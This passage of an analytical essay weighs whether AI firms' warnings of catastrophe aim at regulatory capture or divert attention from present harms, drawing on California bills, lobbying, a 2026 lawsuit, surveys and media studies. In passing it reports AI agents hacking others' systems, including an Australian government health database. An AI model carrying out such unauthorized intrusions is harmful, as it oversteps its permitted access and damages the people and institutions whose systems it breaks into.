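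Anthropic came closer to supporting SB 1047 than its main rivals did. It offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, above all by not punishing companies before any harm had occurred. In August Wiener's side granted most of its requests. The amended bill created no new regulatory agency and let the attorney general seek penalties only if a model had caused catastrophic harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, expected that lawyers would still scare most companies into complying. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

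The federal draft that Merchant attacked in October 2026 also required an imminent risk before the government could block a model. Anthropic has thus twice supported a law on catastrophic risk while asking that the government use its power only when a catastrophe is close. This is better evidence of regulatory capture than OpenAI's request for a license, but a company that sincerely thought early enforcement would be clumsy would ask for the same thing.

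Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill applied to the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

Before the veto, Lovely used the fight over SB 1047 to answer people who think the industry promotes existential risk to avoid regulation. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, for example, had told him that the talk of existential risk was "a play to take all the air out of the room". Lovely replied that the main divide is between the industry and its critics, both those worried about extinction and those worried about present harms. He conceded that a licensing system might favor established companies, but said that SB 1047 relied on liability, and "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability".

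He also cited an estimate that AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received $144 million in 2022, and a report by OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending, of roughly $94 million in AI lobbying in the United States in the first quarter of 2023 alone. In May 2024 Politico reported that technology companies and venture capitalists were spending millions to convince Washington that fears of an AI apocalypse were overblown.

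The Politico report is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole wants lawmakers to be afraid. Lovely's reply is weaker against Merchant's claim about individual companies, because Altman could benefit from frightening investors and customers and still oppose laws written by frightened legislators.

### SB 53, state laws and campaign money

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a weaker bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the first. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophe by the same casualty and damage thresholds as Anthropic's later federal draft. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European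 rules instead.

Anthropic already published such plans, so the law added little burden. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Merchant made almost the same accusation a year later, but he objected that Anthropic's federal bill would require almost nothing, while Sacks had objected that the company was helping to burden start-ups with state laws. SB 53 puts its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it looks more like the kind of law Merchant describes.

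Other companies and investors put more effort into stopping the states from regulating. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed it, while OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted a single federal standard in place of state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Blackburn, who had questioned Altman about Garth Brooks, led the effort, partly because the ban threatened a Tennessee law that protects musicians' voices from AI imitation. The White House paused a draft order against state AI laws after it leaked in November, according to an article carried by the National Education Policy Center, but Trump signed such an order in December, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

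The House ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws on discrimination and chatbots as well as laws on catastrophic risk. Lovely's account predicts this, because he thinks the companies oppose both kinds of regulation. Merchant's account predicts that they would attack the laws on present harms and leave the laws on catastrophic risk in place.

Companies and their backers also took different sides in the elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state bill on catastrophic AI risk. Meta set up its own political groups to back candidates friendly to AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates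 who favor AI safeguards.

The AI industry's best-funded political group began by attacking the author of a bill on catastrophic AI risk, which it would not have done if the industry were using fear of catastrophe to get the laws it wanted. Anthropic is the exception, because it warns of catastrophe, spends money to elect people who take the warnings seriously and drafts a law for them to pass. It is reasonable to suspect Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, but its money also helped candidates who might vote for a stricter law than the one it drafted.

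### Laws and bargains on present harms

The other part of the diversion claim, that attention to catastrophe crowds out action on present harms, has less support. In May 2023, when Hollywood's writers were four weeks into their strike, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September the writers won a contract under which AI can't be credited as a writer and its output doesn't count as source material. The second rule blocked the cheap rewrites of AI scripts that striking writers had expected in May. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI.

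Merchant celebrated the strike in his Los Angeles Times column, calling it the first workplace battle between humans and AI and writing that the humans had won. Doom talk had not persuaded the writers that resistance was futile. But the contract covered a well-organized profession and left open whether studios could train AI on writers' work. It also came from a strike, so it is weak evidence of how legislators divide their attention.

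The EU's AI Act is a better test, because lawmakers wrote much of it before the alarm of 2023 and finished it afterwards. The Commission's draft of April 2021 dealt mainly with uses such as hiring, credit and education. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that might pose "systemic risk". These additions did not replace the rules about present harms, since the final Act of 2024 kept the rules on hiring and banned most systems for reading workers' emotions.

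The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but that November the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules, including those on hiring, to as late as December 2027. Its stated reasons were delays in technical standards and the cost to European companies, which have little to do with fear of extinction.

The US Congress has passed no general law on catastrophic AI risk that could have crowded out other AI rules. It did pass the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed it after businesses complained. By June 2026, states including New York, Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut were addressing some mix of AI safety, cybersecurity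 and fairness, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

Critics have stronger evidence about labor. When Britain held an international AI safety summit in November 2023, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals protested that it focused on speculative dangers and left out workers and communities already affected by AI. Because a summit has limited seats and time, the attention to catastrophe probably did come at the expense of other concerns there. In California, Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and two weeks later vetoed SB 7, which unions called the "No Robo Bosses" bill. It would have required employers to tell workers about automated decisions and barred them from relying on software alone to discipline or fire people.

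Newsom's record beyond those two decisions weakens the case that catastrophe had crowded out labor. In 2023, before California had any bill on AI catastrophe, he vetoed a union-backed bill requiring human drivers in self-driving trucks. In 2024, he vetoed another version in the same month as SB 1047. That month he also signed laws protecting performers from unauthorized AI copies and requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. In October 2025, on the same day he vetoed SB 7, he signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

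Labor bills failed in California whether a bill on AI catastrophe passed, failed or didn't exist. Employers' opposition is a simpler explanation than diversion. The best objection Lovely could think of to SB 1047 was that it used up political capital legislators might have spent on something else. Nobody can rule this out, because there is no way to count the bills legislators never wrote. But California's bills on artists and chatbots passed, and many of SB 1047's opponents had spoken favorably of bills on present harms.

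### The lawsuit of November 2026

Public Citizen, a consumer group, distrusted AI companies' warnings for much the same reasons as Merchant. In 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter about AI's threat to infrastructure such as hospitals and water systems. JB Branch of Public Citizen replied that the companies had fought "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and were now crying for help.

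On November 12 the group and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, using such warnings against the companies that had made them. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs agree with these statements, writing that "Defendants are not wrong".

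The case rests on California's unfair competition law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint treats five practices as unlawful, including developing AGI and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. No court had ruled on the case by November 13. Slowing down voluntarily also carries legal risk. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that in September another group of plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

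The nonprofits' lawsuit shows how doom talk can work against the companies. In their complaint, the nonprofits treat present harms and catastrophe as one problem. They begin with attacks that AI agents had already carried out, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and argue that worse will follow as the models improve. But the complaint also gives the diversion claim some support. To sue under this law, the nonprofits have to show that the companies' conduct caused them a loss, and they say that dealing with the dangers of advanced AI has forced them to take resources away from other planned work.

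## Whether surveys and experiments show distraction or sales

The nonprofits in that lawsuit were describing their own resources, but the diversion claim also implies that members of the public who hear about extinction will worry less about bias or lost jobs. In 2024, two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports no consistent sign of distraction.

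### The headline experiments

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May one 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone.

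Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The table gives the estimated effects of the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, corrected for the many hypotheses in the study. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

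| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
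| Capability, immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates for immediate harm is a decrease. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. That experiment had no British participants, so the drop could have been real among Britons, but chance is the simpler explanation. The June participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

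*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited the paper as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes made a more careful claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

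Her caution is right, because the participants read five headlines on one occasion, while the public has heard such warnings for more than three years. A participant can also give both kinds of harm a nine, whereas an editor with one front page or a senator with time for one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review of research, makes the same distinction: the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

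*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) gives an example of what such experiments would miss. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of that May's statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. She could have given that speech even if voters were as worried about bias as before. The speech is weak evidence of diversion, since the EU kept its rules on hiring, but the behavior of officials is the right place to look for it.

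Longer exposure can change minds a good deal. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Afterward, the median attendee put the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 70 percent. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. But attendees had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the survey did not cover their worries about present harms.

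Campaigners who want the public to act on AI have found that talking about extinction is a poor way to rouse people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction is a weak distraction, because it moves people less than the harms it is supposed to distract from. But television time spent on extinction would also displace messages that would have moved people more. This version of the diversion claim is better than the one Hoes and Gilardi tested, because it doesn't require anyone to stop caring about present harms.

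### What the news covers

The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", repeated the diversion claim to the BBC in May 2026. She said the companies are "saying 'look over here,' never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation" (quoted in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

If the companies had succeeded in using doom talk as a distraction, extinction should take up much of the news about AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. Only 7.2 percent covered existential risks. About a quarter covered economic risks such as lost jobs, 13.6 percent covered privacy and 13.0 percent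 covered discrimination. Only 1.9 percent covered the environment, about a quarter of the share for existential risks, so Bender's complaint fits the environment much better than labor.

These figures are rough. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, and they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the harms. In a check against 1,060 harms they had sorted by hand, it put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category. They also pooled nearly three years of news, which could hide a burst of extinction stories in the spring of 2023. Detecting diversion would require tracking coverage week by week to see whether stories about bias fell when stories about extinction rose.

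*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI (2024)* found that the share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7 percent before ChatGPT to 44.8 percent after it, and that vague references to "AI risks" became more common. Readers can't tell from these references whether the risk is a biased hiring program or the end of humanity. *Disappointment or hype? (2026)* found that three leading American newspapers emphasized everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures.

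The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks reports of AI incidents, notes that these seem to be getting more media attention but have shrunk as a share of all AI news. News about product launches and business deals is a likelier reason for the smaller share than talk of extinction, which is a small part even of the coverage of harms. In British coverage in 2018, nearly 60 percent of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

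This research supports Merchant's complaint about inevitability better than it supports the diversion claim. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times, the Dutch de Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from 2020 to 2023. They found that all three repeatedly treated AI's impact as unavoidable, though its course was uncertain. In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães said that journalists had "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" by doing so, and that they should have given more room to people who called for resistance.

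### What AI researchers fear

If the fear of extinction came mainly from company marketing, it should be rare among researchers with nothing to sell. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers who had published AI papers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They emailed 99,516 people in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of those invited.

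Existential risk was the top worry of 3.4 percent of respondents. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, while 8.8 percent named misinformation, 7.1 percent lost jobs and 5.1 percent hype. The figure for existential risk is low partly because the team counted worries about aligning and controlling AI separately, at 4.0 percent. Naming a top worry also doesn't show how likely someone thinks each risk is, since a person who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity may still name misinformation, which is already happening.

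In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, about 15 percent of those invited, on the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, but answers varied widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent.

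The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that people who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median estimate of 5 percent. This is a good reply to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part, but a poor one to Dietterich's objection that asking for a probability of extinction suggests there is something to fear. People who have barely considered a question are the most likely to take a hint from its wording.

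Even so, the two surveys count against the idea that companies invented the fear. Of the researchers who answered O'Donovan's team, 77 percent worked in universities or research organizations, and AI Impacts found a median estimate of at least 5 percent in both industry and academia. Company researchers in the newer survey were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which would be surprising if fear is good for business.

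Industry ties weaken this inference somewhat. University researchers may have company funding, have worked at a company or hope to work at one, and most respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Most of the company researchers were not executives, the people Merchant accuses. All these answers came before AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, so researchers may be more worried now.

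The newer survey supports Merchant's argument in one respect. If so few researchers put extinction first, extinction's prominence in public debate doesn't reflect what most of them worry about. O'Donovan and colleagues blame a few powerful voices. Some are company heads, but others, such as Yudkowsky, are not.

### Whether warnings sell

Doom talk can work as advertising only if people who hear that AI is dangerous conclude that it is powerful. Hoes and Gilardi's results give this limited support. Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But a company buying software for its call center needs to believe that AI can handle calls, which is different from believing that it can cause a catastrophe. In May the researchers also asked participants how powerful they thought AI was, which is closer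 to Merchant's premise. They don't discuss the answers in their article, though the data are public.

Investors may need less persuading. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, summarized an article by Ian Krietzberg of Puck, who called AI doom talk an investment strategy. Venture capitalists depend on the enormous growth of a small share of the companies they back, so they look for products that could upend whole industries and fear missing one. David Noble found something similar among factory managers.

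Krietzberg also argued that the strategy has hurt the industry's reputation, because the public has spent years hearing executives say that AI could eliminate half of all jobs and perhaps humanity. The same claim can attract investors and alienate the public. If AI will replace half of all office workers, an investor can buy a share of the savings, while an office worker may lose a job. A company can also raise money in weeks, while resentment builds over years. Once a company sells its shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November, its investors have more reason to care about that resentment.

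It is unclear how much of the resentment comes from doom talk. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 British government survey of the public. In these surveys, 28 percent of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9 percent of the researchers. The harms the public chose most often were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. Any of these could damage the industry's reputation even if its executives never mentioned extinction. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media analysis company Carma, listed a "Gen Z backlash" among the topics it examined for the first half of 2026, but the listing doesn't show what caused the backlash.

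Carma's figures for 2025 fit poorly with Merchant's idea that frightening statements win publicity, which then brings in money. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* drew on 12,000 articles and found that Anthropic had 4 percent of the coverage of AI companies, while OpenAI had 22 percent. Amodei had 4 percent of the coverage of AI leaders, and Altman had 33 percent. Anthropic's reputation for caution had not brought it much more favorable coverage. These figures predate Claude Mythos and do not measure the effect on customers. But Anthropic held its record share offering the following year, so a company can evidently raise a lot of money without dominating the news.

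In 2023, Merchant was most concerned with corporate customers, whose motives are hard to separate. Executives could say in a survey whether they bought AI to save money or because they feared falling behind, but their answers could not easily establish whether a warning had prompted either motive. They might also cite savings rather than admit to fear.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a warning on a decision to buy or invest. Carma counted articles, and Hoes and Gilardi asked people about AI's dangers, not about their spending. An experiment could isolate that effect by giving two groups of purchasing managers the same description of a product, adding a warning to one group's copy, and comparing what each group would pay. If Merchant is right, the managers who read the warning would pay more.
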